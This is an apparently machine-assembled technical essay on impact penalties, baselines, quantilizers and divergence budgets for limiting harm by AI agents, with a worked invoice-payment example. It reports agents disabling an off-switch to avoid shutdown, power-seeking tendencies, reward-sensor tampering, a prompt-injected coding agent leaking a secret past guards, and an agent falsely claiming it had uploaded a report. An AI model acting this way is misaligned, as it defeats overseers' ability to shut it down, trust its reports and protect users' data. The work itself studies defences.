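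In the Box gridworld, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. Neither push is exactly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state is therefore the same for both, and agents trained with it took the shorter path. Relative reachability penalizes the corner push more because it makes more states unreachable, and agents trained with it took the longer, safer path.

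However, the measure is less sensitive to the size of a harm than this suggests. Suppose the shop has 100 antique chairs that nobody can repair, and the state records only which ones are broken. At first, all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations are reachable. Breaking one chair puts half of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5 if distance doesn't matter. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking all 100 raises it to just under 1, so an agent that has broken ten chairs incurs almost no further penalty for breaking the other ninety. Weighting the states, which Krakovna and colleagues suggest as future work, could partly correct this. Relative reachability also ignores gains in the agent's own options, which matters when someone wants to switch the agent off.

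Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, count gains as well as losses. Their method, AUP, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which the agent isn't trying to maximize. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward of kind i that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s. The penalty is

Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) | / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, nothing).

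The auxiliary rewards can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, but five were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. They argue that this works because very different goals depend on the same things, so an action that spoils one goal tends to spoil many.

In the Correction gridworld, the agent is about to be shut down and can prevent this by disabling an off-switch. Shutdown would make every auxiliary reward unattainable, so disabling the switch greatly changes how much of each reward the agent can attain, and the agent is penalized for it. Relative reachability failed here because staying switched on doesn't remove any options.

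Even AUP needs to look ahead to get this right. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch at once makes 250 attainable. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so 249 is attainable. The penalty is 1/249, or about 0.004, and the version of AUP without a world model did disable the switch. The successful version simulated nine steps and compared a running agent with one that was off. AUP also ignores anything that doesn't affect the auxiliary rewards. If the shop's auxiliary rewards concern only cash and stock, the system can sell its customers' addresses without penalty.

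### Baselines that reward the wrong thing

The starting state is the most obvious baseline, but the world changes even without the agent. In the Sushi gridworld of Krakovna and colleagues, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, that can't be undone, so agents that used this baseline with a relative reachability or AUP penalty took the dish off the belt. The shop's system might similarly stop the clerk from selling old stock, because a sale takes the shop further from its starting state.

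A baseline in which the agent never acts removes this incentive but creates another. The Vase gridworld shows what can go wrong with a baseline like Armstrong and Levinstein's. The agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Under a discounted relative reachability penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An agent with no penalty got almost the best possible score. In the shop, the system could rescue an order that the carrier was about to lose, take the credit, and then let the carrier lose it.

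Turner and colleagues' remedy is stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized for a change once, when it makes it, and has no reason to undo the change afterwards. The table gives some of their results.

| Baseline and what counts | Accepts shutdown | Leaves the vase safe | Doesn't block a moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, all changes | yes | yes | yes |
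| Never acting, all changes | yes | no | yes |
| Starting state, all changes | no | yes | no |
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability: never acting, losses only | no | no | yes |

These worlds are tiny, and the outcomes depend on details. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents given a penalty with a starting-state baseline left the off-switch alone, the opposite of the third row. They also found that relative reachability keeps the vase safe if it counts only whether a state can be reached, regardless of how long that takes.

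Stepwise inaction also works badly as a baseline when doing nothing would be disastrous. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent is driving along a winding road. Letting go of the wheel at any moment would cause a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say that it is hard to define one for every task. Such a default would resemble a trusted base policy.

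### Size of change against rarity

Suppose each state of the shop is a list of yes-or-no facts, every combination is reachable at first, and relative reachability ignores distance. The table compares three things that a system might do in every case.

| What the system always does | Clerk's rate | Maximum divergence | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the sofa in an unused loading bay | one in a million | 13.8 nats | 0 |
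| Cuts the fabric for the order | one in two | 0.7 nats | 0.5 |
| Sends the customer's address to an advertiser | one in a million | 13.8 nats | 0.5 |

The impact measure gives no penalty for moving the sofa to the loading bay, since anyone can move it back. This is its main advantage over a divergence budget, which treats that harmless but unusual move exactly like leaking an address. But the impact measure penalizes cutting fabric, which is ordinary but irreversible work, as much as the leak, so a penalty weight high enough to prevent the leak may also stop the shop from making sofas.

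An impact measure can still limit harm, though not in proportion to the clerk's record. If the average penalty must stay below D, and the harm carries a penalty of at least d whenever it happens, then

probability of harm ≤ D/d.

With D = 0.01 and d = 0.5, the limit is 2%, whether the clerk leaks an address once in 1,000 cases or never. If she leaks one in a million cases, a tenfold limit on every probability ratio would cap the probability of a leak at one in 100,000, and nobody would have to decide how bad a leak is. A harm that the impact measure scores as zero has no limit at all. For example, a system could overcharge every customer and refund those who complain, and the shop's accounts would remain fully reversible.

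### Tests on language-model agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures work only in simple settings such as gridworlds, because they require the agent to observe the state. Relative reachability in its exact form also needs a value for every pair of states, which is infeasible in a setting like a shop. Recent work on agents that call tools mostly pursues the same aim as these measures without using their mathematics.

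*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It replaces AUP's attainable rewards with scores from other models. Each score compares a proposed action with a cautious default, and the weight on the total difference rises after a violation and falls after safe steps. The paper tests this on text adventure games in which people had labelled unethical acts, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the player and five smaller Claude models as the scorers. The table shows results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps.

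| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the cautious default | 0% | 35.0 |

The penalty halved the violations with little or no loss of reward, but under the strictest target the player lost much of its gain over the default. Overman and Bayati also prove that the long-run average loss cannot exceed the target, whatever situations arise, provided the default is always safe. The proof allows for extra losses at the start. If a weight of 1 were enough to force the default everywhere, then with a 5% target the proof would guarantee only that the average loss over the first 100 steps is at most 16%. That allowance would take 11 million steps to fall to one in a million. The method also learns from violations after they happen. Overman and Bayati say it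 isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, which are the harms a divergence budget is mainly for.

Other recent systems score tool calls by whether they can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) searches for a sequence of calls that would reverse the proposed one. A call with a true inverse can score up to 1, a call that can only be compensated for scores less, and a call that permanently uses something up or has effects outside the system scores 0. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which cites relative reachability as a precedent, instead has developers declare in advance how reversible each kind of call is. It also reports that POLAR rejects calls that score below a threshold. Such scores are practical, but giving every irreversible call a 0 brings back the problem of the Box gridworld, because scrapping one sofa gets the same score as scrapping the entire stock.

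*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects against a third kind of baseline, the set of changes that the user authorized. Eleven models each attempted 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model made a change outside that set, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. Much of this came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where any change the model made before asking a question counted as a violation. But even on clear requests, 4.1% of the successful runs included an unauthorized change, which shows that a system can achieve the intended result and still cause side effects. The paper did not test a penalty for reducing these side effects, and it counted unauthorized changes without judging how harmful they were.

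### Quantilizing over states

Instead of penalizing change, a designer can quantilize over states, which means choosing at random among the best ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied this for agents whose observed reward is sometimes wrong. They call the states where this happens corrupt. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. They prove that without some assumption about where corruption can occur, no agent can do much better than the worst one, because the robot could get the same readings if the shower's reward were accurate and the kitchen's were corrupt.

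Their simplest result therefore assumes a good deal. True and observed rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at most k of the N states are corrupt. The agent can get from any state to any other and can stay wherever it likes. High rewards are also common, so that for every threshold δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. The agent wanders until it has visited every state, picks one uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. The guarantee follows in four steps:

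1. At least (1 − δ)N states pass the threshold.
2. At most k of those are corrupt, so the agent picks a corrupt one with probability at most k/((1 − δ)N). Its true reward may then be 0.
3. Otherwise its true reward is at least δ, so the average is at least δ · (1 − k/((1 − δ)N)).
4. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(k/N), which gives an average true reward of at least (1 − √(k/N))².

If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the quantilizer's average true reward is at least 0.94, whereas an agent that maximizes observed reward may settle in the corrupt state and get no true reward. The quantilizer's average stays high because no state becomes more than 1/(1 − δ) = 32 times as likely as under a uniform choice, so the corrupt state's probability rises from 0.1% to at most 3.2%.

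Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The true reward was 0.9 for goal tiles and 0.1 for empty ones. The last column gives the true reward an agent would get by choosing among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile with equal probability.

| Goal tiles | Ordinary Q-learning | Quantilizer, three thresholds | Even pick |
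|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

The quantilizer did far better than Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method. With two or four goal tiles, it did about as well as expected from the even pick, but with one goal tile it did much worse than expected. All three thresholds, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, should select the same tiles, so the wide range in the first row must come from something else, perhaps from runs in which the agent hadn't found the goal before it chose. The theorem doesn't cover this grid, because most tiles have low rewards.

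The main difficulty for the shop is the method's assumptions. A system that has to visit every state before choosing would cause each disaster once. Staying in one good state is also rarely possible. Everitt and colleagues extend the method to agents that move among several states, but that version is too demanding to run, and its guarantee weakens when the agent spends most of its time moving between states.

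The method also uses no trusted record. Its base is uniform over states, so the protection depends on how the designers divide the world into states. Everitt and colleagues give a case in which one action leads to an honest state, while many others lead to a single corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. A soft-max agent, which chooses actions at random with a preference for high observed reward, ends up in the corrupt state nearly all the time, but the state quantilizer chooses it only half the time. If the designers had described the corrupt situation as 99 separate states, the quantilizer would choose a corrupt state 99% of the time.

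### Why a uniform base favours power

The same dependence on counting makes a uniform base dangerous when some outcomes require power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified Pac-Man game. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with a cherry or an apple. Whenever death has the highest utility, swapping its utility with the cherry's or the apple's gives two assignments that make survival best. So of the six ways to assign three different utilities to these outcomes, four favour survival and two favour death.

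Turner and Tadepalli's theorem extends this count to any procedure that designers can redirect by changing its goal. If each goal that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n distinct rearrangements that lead to the larger set, then at least n times as many goals lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. Staying alive, keeping options open and gaining resources all make more outcomes available, which is why they use the term "power-seeking".

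A quantilizer with a uniform base over outcomes doesn't escape the argument. With three equally likely outcomes, its chance of choosing death is:

| Fraction q | Death ranked first | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Averaged over all rankings of the outcomes, the quantilizer survives two times in three at every q, because each outcome is equally likely to hold each rank. Milder optimization leaves this average unchanged and only spreads the tendency to survive more evenly over the goals. If the shop's system could bring about 1,000 final situations and 990 of them required it to control the company's bank accounts, a uniform quantilizer would choose a situation requiring that control 99% of the time on average, even at q = 1, where it doesn't optimize at all.

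The quantilizer's usual guarantee still holds here, but it rules out nothing, because the base probability of taking control is h = 0.99 and ten times that is more than 1. If the base is instead the clerk's own record, in which she takes control of the accounts at most once in a million cases, the same tenfold limit caps the probability of taking control at one in 100,000. This cap holds for every goal the designers might choose, no matter how many situations control would open up.

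The theorem counts goals, and designers don't pick goals at random, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular system will seek power. But it is a good reason not to treat a uniform base as a cautious default. The argument could also apply to an imitator that is unsure what the clerk would do and spreads probability over things she never does.

### Final states and the means to them

Everitt and colleagues let their agent reach its chosen state by random walking "or otherwise", and a budget on final states also doesn't restrict the route. Suppose the clerk gets sofas delivered on time in 60% of cases. In one of every 1,000 on-time deliveries, she gives the customer somebody else's delivery slot without asking. A system that is also on time in 60% of cases, but always by taking another customer's slot, has zero divergence from the clerk if the final state records only whether this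 customer's sofa arrived on time.

When the state also includes other customers' delivery dates, the difference becomes measurable, with a KL divergence of 0.6 × ln 1,000 = 4.1 nats and a maximum divergence of 6.9 nats. An impact measure also misses changes that the state description leaves out, and adding the missing variables to the description fixes this too.

To capture temporary harms, the state must include past events as well as present facts. If the system lends a customer's new sofa to a showroom for a week and then delivers it on the right day, the final stock, accounts and delivery dates are all in order, so the state must also include a record of the loan. With enough such records, the budget restricts harmless methods again, as a budget over actions does. Armstrong and Levinstein use billions of variables to try to cover side effects without naming them, but when the base is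 a clerk, each extra variable also adds another of her habits that the system must share.

### Measuring optimization in bits

A different use of outcome distributions is to measure how strongly a system is optimizing. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2008 to rank all possible outcomes by the system's preferences and count how many are at least as good as the one it achieved:

optimization = log₂ ( number of possible outcomes / number at least as good ).

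If there are 1,024 possible delivery schedules and the system achieves the fourth best, the score is log₂(1,024/4) = 8 bits. Each additional bit halves the number of schedules that are at least as good as the one achieved.

The count has the same weakness as a uniform base. If the shop splits each of the 1,020 worse schedules into 1,000 versions by weather, the same result scores 18 bits. Later proposals avoid this by replacing the count with the probability of doing at least as well under some default, such as the world without the system. With the clerk as the default, a result she would match or beat once in 1,024 cases scores 10 bits.

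Such scores can differ widely from bits of divergence over actions:

- The clerk answers yes or no to an offer with equal probability, and a system always says yes. That is one bit over actions. If yes leads to a result that would occur once in a million cases had nobody answered, the score against that default is 20 bits.
- Always using the same one of the clerk's eight memo wordings takes 3 bits over actions but, if nobody reads the memo, has no effect on the outcome score.
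- A system that copies the clerk exactly has zero divergence, but on a lucky day it scores 10 bits, and with no ties between outcomes it averages 1.44.

The first gap disappears if the clerk is the default for both measurements. She says yes half the time, so the result isn't rare for her. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence over outcomes cannot exceed the divergence over actions. A budget then also limits the average score. With a maximum-divergence budget of B nats over outcomes, the average is at most B + 1 nats, and a quantilizer reaches this limit. With a KL budget of B nats, the highest possible average s satisfies s − 1 − ln s = B. For B = 10, the limits are 11 nats and 13.6 nats, or about 16 and 20 bits.

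However, a low score doesn't show that an outcome is safe, because the ranking reflects only the system's preferences. If it ranks schedules by delivery time, two equally fast schedules get the same score even if one requires drivers to work through the night. Everitt and colleagues' corrupt tile had the highest observed reward on a small grid, so an agent could reach it with less than 5 bits of optimization.

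## Choosing an outcome space for one task, with numbers

A developer can compare outcome spaces by choosing one policy worth having, finding the smallest budget in each space that permits it, and calculating how much harm that budget would also permit. The example below and its numbers are invented.

The furniture shop has grown into a chain and wants an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. For each invoice, the agent writes a 30-sentence report and issues a payment. The base policy imitates the accounts clerks. It pays an unapproved account once in 100,000 invoices, so the harm event has probability h = 10⁻⁵. The useful policy differs from the base in four ways, which are independent of one another and of the account paid.

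| Change | Base | Useful policy | Largest ratio | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of each sentence | four equally likely | always the same one | 4³⁰ ≈ 10¹⁸ | 41.6 nats |
| Explains the amount | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.37 nats |
| Pays early | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.83 nats |
| Uses a new payment tool | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 4.61 nats |

For independent changes, the ratios multiply and the KL divergences add.

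### The smallest budget that permits the useful policy

Meanings leave out the report's wording but keep its content and the payment call. Actions leave out the whole report and keep the tool, account, amount and date. Plan steps keep the account, amount and date. Predicted states are ledger entries, which record who received how much and when.

| Outcome space | Changes it counts | Ratio needed | Harm cap |
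|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | all four | 8 × 10²⁰ | none |
| Meanings | explanation, timing, tool | 720 | 0.0072 |
| Actions | timing, tool | 400 | 0.004 |
| Plan steps | timing | 4 | 0.00004 + execution error |
| Predicted states | timing | 4 | 0.00004 + world-model error |

Each cap is the ratio times h, as for any maximum-divergence budget. If the chain pays 50,000 invoices a year, the base policy sends one payment to an unapproved account every two years. A policy within the action budget could send up to 200 such payments a year on average, and one within the state budget could send up to two, plus any that the world model fails to predict. These are worst cases, and the useful policy itself pays unapproved accounts no more often than the base policy does.

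A token budget with a ratio of 400 would give the same cap as the action budget. But the agent could then fix the wording of only four of the 30 sentences, since 4⁴ = 256 and 4⁵ = 1,024, and it could make none of the other changes in full.

### The break-even error

The state budget gives a lower cap than the action budget only if the world-model error is below 0.004 − 0.00004, or about 0.004. The relevant error is how far the model underestimates this harm on the agent's own plans. To show with 95% confidence that this error is below 0.004, the chain would need to carry out about 760 of those plans without a wrong payment that the model had failed to predict. Showing that it is below 0.00004, where it would at most double the cap, would take about 75,000 plans.

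The new tool is the most likely source of error, because the base uses it for only 1% of invoices. Suppose all the base's wrong payments came from this tool, which sometimes fills in an account from an outdated list. The tool then pays the wrong account once in 1,000 uses, so a policy that always uses it pays the wrong account 100 times as often as the base does. A world model that treats the two tools as equally reliable predicts no change in the rate of wrong payments. Its error is 0.00099, so the correct state cap is 0.00103 instead of 0.00004. The action cap of 0.004 still holds, because the base's record already includes the tool's mistakes.

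For plan steps, the same break-even applies to the chance that the money goes to an unapproved account when the plan named an approved one. An ordinary program can copy the account number from the plan into the payment call so that the agent can't change it. This wouldn't help if a tool overwrites the number.

The chain might try to lower the action cap by adding the new tool to the base after supervised use, as the shop could with the carrier's tracking service. If the new base uses the tool for half of all payments, the useful policy needs a ratio of only 8. But from the old record, we know only that the tool fails at most once in 1,000 uses, so the new base could pay the wrong account once in 2,000 payments, and the cap stays at 8 × 0.0005 = 0.004. If none of 30,000 supervised payments with the tool goes to the wrong account, the tool's failure rate is below 0.0001 with 95% confidence,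 and the cap falls to about 0.00044.

Giving up the new tool is easier. The other three changes need an action ratio of 4, which gives a cap of 0.00004 without a world model. Whether the tool is worth a hundredfold increase in the cap is a business decision.

### The same case with other divergences

A policy that pays an unapproved account half the time, and otherwise copies the base, has a KL divergence of

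0.5 · ln(0.5/10⁻⁵) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/(1 − 10⁻⁵)) ≈ 5.1 nats.

The useful policy has a KL divergence of about 47 nats over tokens, 5.8 over meanings, 5.4 over actions and 0.83 over states. A budget just large enough to permit that policy also permits this fraud when set over meanings or actions, and easily permits it over tokens, but rules the fraud out when set over states.

| Outcome space | KL needed | KL cap | Chi-squared cap | Maximum-divergence cap |
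|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 47 nats | none | none | none |
| Meanings | 5.8 nats | 0.56 | 0.073 | 0.0072 |
| Actions | 5.4 nats | 0.53 | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Plan steps or states | 0.83 nats | 0.10 | 0.0048 | 0.00004 |

The caps in the last row leave out execution and world-model error. Even in the best space, a KL budget lets the agent pay an unapproved account in one case in ten, about 2,500 times the maximum-divergence cap. Even over meanings, one of the less suitable spaces here, a maximum-divergence budget gives a lower cap than a KL budget over states with a perfect world model. So a developer who can enforce a limit on the ratio gains more by doing so than by moving a KL budget to a better space.

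### A harm that the ledger does not record

Suppose the base also emails a supplier's bank details to an outsider once in a million invoices. The ledger records only money, not who has seen the details, so an agent can leak them every time with zero divergence over states. Over actions, leaking them every time would require a probability ratio of a million. The action budget allows a ratio of at most 400, which caps the probability of a leak at 0.0004 per invoice.

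The chain can enforce both budgets at once without blocking the useful policy, which needs a ratio of 4 over states and 400 over actions.

| Budget | Cap on wrong accounts | Cap on leaks |
|---|---|---|
| States, ratio 4 | 0.00004 + world-model error | none |
| Actions, ratio 400 | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| Both | the lower of the two | 0.0004 |

The chain's state could instead include a record of who received which data. The cap on this leak would then be 0.000004 plus world-model error. Other harms that the state doesn't record would remain uncapped, whereas the action budget covers any that appear in the actions.

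When several outcome spaces show the same harm, the lowest of their caps applies. Multiplying the caps would require independent failures, which there is rarely reason to expect. For different harms, the sum of the caps limits the chance that at least one occurs. With a world-model error of 0.001, the chance of a wrong payment or a leak is at most 0.00104 + 0.0004 = 0.00144.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, state the same rule for three safety layers that each hold with a known probability. All three hold together with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, whether or not their failures are independent. The paper also gives a supposedly tighter bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. This bound is exact for two layers but wrong for three. If three layers all fail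 together in one case in ten and never fail otherwise, it gives a 1.0 probability that all three hold, while the true figure is 0.9. The mistake is serious because developers should expect joint failures when the same language model runs several layers, as Bensalem and colleagues point out, so the simple sum is safer to use.

### What layered limits have achieved in tests

No one seems to have published a test of two divergence budgets used together. The closest evidence comes from agents that work under several layers of rules, where the question is also which harms each layer can detect.

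Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a leak much like the one above. A coding agent has to upload a status report to an approved service, and an instruction planted in a file tells it to send a secret to the same service. A guard checks each proposed tool call, including its destination, and a sandbox runs the agent's tools without network access. Since the sandbox also blocks legitimate uploads, a third component can deliver requests the guard has approved. The researchers ran an open model on a small set of tasks and then on a larger set, and judged harm by what the service received and which files changed.

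| Setting | Harmful runs, small set | Harmful runs, larger set | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 | 32 of 32 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 | 32 of 32 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 18 of 32 |
| Both, with delivery | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 | 32 of 32 |
| Both, with delivery and a text check | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 | 32 of 32 |

Delivery restored both the useful uploads and the leaks, because the rule checked where a request was going but not what it contained. An action budget has the same gap if its actions include an email's recipient but not its text. The chain's budget would then miss bank details that the agent pasted into a routine message to the wrong supplier.

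The text check refused any upload that contained a complete line from a file of secrets. In both remaining failures, which were repeats of one task, the agent sent the secret value without the label before it. The check's outcome space therefore put a harmful text in the harmless class.

A stricter rule then blocked both attacks but also both legitimate reports. It accepted only four exact strings, and the agent had typed a backslash and the letter n where the rule expected a line break. When Singh and Srinivasa made the rule treat those as equivalent, it accepted both legitimate reports and still rejected both attacks. These results only illustrate the difference between comparing strings and comparing contents, because they come from four runs on one pair of tasks, with a rule written after the failure.

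Sometimes the missing fact is which record an action should have affected. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested an assistant inside working business software. It completed 23 of 25 tasks with all of its safety layers and stopped safely on the other two, but completed only 17 with layers removed, partly because it lost the clear error messages that had helped it correct its mistakes. In two of the less protected runs, the assistant changed the wrong record. The software's own checks allowed this because the user had permission to make the change and the request was valid in form. In the invoice case, the equivalent error is paying an approved account that belongs to a different supplier. The harm event as defined doesn't include this error, and a space that records only "approved account" can't show it, so the recorded action must also include whether the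 account belongs to the supplier on the invoice.

In other cases, the missing fact is who made the request. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) compared rules on nine reconstructed incidents. Rules that looked only at tools and their arguments blocked four. Adding a cryptographic check of who had sent the request blocked all nine, because in the other five an outsider had asked for something that the owner was allowed to do. Kodathala wrote the simpler version himself as a stand-in for another design, so the result is better evidence about the missing information than about that design.

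Kodathala also tested a list of known payees on simulated banking tasks. The list blocked all seven payments and other calls that served the attacker, but also one legitimate payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models. No attack had fully succeeded even without the list, so it did more harm than good on these tasks, as he acknowledges. A maximum-divergence budget has the same problem with any supplier the base has never paid. The chain needs a separate route for new suppliers, such as a person who approves the first payment.

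These small tests, run by people who built or designed the systems being tested, support the modest conclusion that adding a layer helped when it could detect something the existing layers missed. *SafeMind* (2025) reports a similar pattern for agents that control a body in a simulated environment. Their safety rate rose as the researchers added checks on the task, the plan and each action in turn.

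### A procedure for choosing

The invoice case suggests the following steps:

1. Name the harm event and estimate its base probability h, using the upper end of the confidence interval.
2. List the outcome spaces, and reject any in which a harmful outcome can look the same as a harmless one.
3. Take a policy that would be worth having, and compute the largest ratio it needs in each remaining space.
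4. Multiply each ratio by h to get the harm cap.
5. Add the error that the space brings with it: harmful texts that the grouping tool classes as harmless, payments that depart from the plan, or harms that the world model fails to predict.
6. Choose the space with the lowest total. If even that is too high, drop the change that needs the largest ratio, or collect more evidence about it.
7. For every serious harm that the chosen space doesn't show, add a budget in a space that does.

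Step 1 affects every later step. If the chain's record contains 300,000 invoices and three wrong payments, the estimated error rate is 10⁻⁵, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. Using the upper bound instead of the estimate raises the action cap from 0.004 to about 0.01.

If the base is a language model, the chain can also search for harmful outputs directly. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's possible replies to a prompt as a tree that branches at each token. Its method steers a search towards harmful replies and adds up the probabilities of the ones it finds. If the classifier labels the replies correctly, the total is a lower limit on h, the true probability of harm, even if the search was badly steered. It can therefore show that an assumed base rate is too low, but not that it is high enough.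 In one of the paper's examples, ordinary sampling found no harmful replies and so gave a lower limit of zero.

The useful policy chosen in step 3 sets the budget, so a developer who includes every convenient change will end up with a large ratio. It is better to calculate the factor each change requires, as in the first table, and weigh it against the benefit of that change. In the invoice case, the fixed wording adds a factor of 10¹⁸ to the token budget and has no value to the chain, while early payment needs a factor of only 4 and may earn a discount.

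Steps 3 and 4 assume the worst about how the agent uses its budget. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead uses calibration data to set a limit on the ratio between the new policy and a safe one. It tries a range of limits and picks the largest one that keeps the estimated risk below a target. This can allow a much larger ratio when the optimized policy has no tendency towards the harm. The safe policy can also be the limited policy from the previous round, and then the ratios multiply, as they do with reference resets.

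Such methods need a lot of data when the target is strict. *CORA* (2026), which applies a related method to agents that operate phone screens, lets an action run only if its risk score is below a threshold. The threshold must satisfy

(harmful actions that would have run + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target,

where n is the number of labelled actions. With a target of 1%, 99 labelled actions can be enough. A target of 0.00004, the state cap in the invoice case, takes at least 24,999, and none of the harmful ones may have scored below the threshold. The guarantee also applies per proposed action. If only a tenth of the proposals run, up to 10% of those could be harmful under a 1% target.

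### A test for each way the choice can fail

| Failure | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The space doesn't show the harm | Plant pairs of plans that differ only in the harm | Both plans give the same outcome |
| The grouping tool splits harmless texts | Reword harmless reports | The divergence rises |
| The grouping tool merges harmful texts with harmless ones | Change one digit of an account number | The divergence stays the same |
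| Execution departs from the plan | Run approved plans on a test ledger | The ledger shows a different account |
| The world model is wrong | Run the plans that the agent ranks highest | The result differs from the prediction |
| The base rate is too low | Search the base model for harmful outputs | Their total probability exceeds h |
| All the layers miss the same harm | Send each planted harm through all of them together | Nothing stops it |

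*TRACE* (2026) describes Pre-Ex-Bench, a suitable generator for the planted plans. It writes harmless plans, inserts a risk of a chosen type and difficulty, and uses another model to filter out poor examples. Each plan is labelled, so the developer can see which types of harm get through. The chain would plant payments to unapproved accounts, payments to the wrong approved supplier, and bank details inside routine emails.

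A check that catches all 300 planted harms could still miss 1% of similar ones. A bigger weakness is that the developer chose those harms, while an optimizer searches for whatever gets through. The developer should also search for harmful plans that pass. BOA, a search tool from Lin and colleagues, does this within a limit on how improbable a sequence may be. They tested it on prompts where all four of their models had behaved safely in the usual single run, in which the model always picks its most likely token. BOA still found unsafe sequences, and Llama-3.1 70B had an average safety score of 0.88, where 1 means every sequence explored was safe. The search took two to six minutes per prompt on average. The models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method doesn't depend on the model.

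Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, ran the rewording test on six guard models, which label replies as safe or unsafe. They paraphrased each reply several times and counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the label. This happened for less than 1% of the replies that a guard had confidently called safe, but for between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently called unsafe. Round figures such as 50% and 75% suggest that there were few replies in the second group. A grouping tool with the same weakness would let an agent move a harmful report into a harmless class by rewording it.

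They then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score, which cut the average rate of changed labels by 45% to 81%. The gain didn't always carry over to unfamiliar styles. When they paraphrased safe replies in styles such as legalese and pirate talk, the trained Granite Guardian changed its label for 27% of them, up from 19% before training.

The rewording test isn't enough by itself. When one version of the training used the average score of the paraphrases as its target, labels rarely changed, largely because the guards had come to rate almost everything as safe, and their accuracy fell. A tool that puts every report in one class would pass the rewording test perfectly, so the developer also has to run the changed-digit test on the same tool.

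The tests should also check what happened instead of relying on the agent's claims or a log. In the experiment with exact strings, the agent claimed after each of the four refusals that it had published the report, although the service had received nothing. For the invoice agent, that means reading the test bank's ledger and the outgoing mail after every run.
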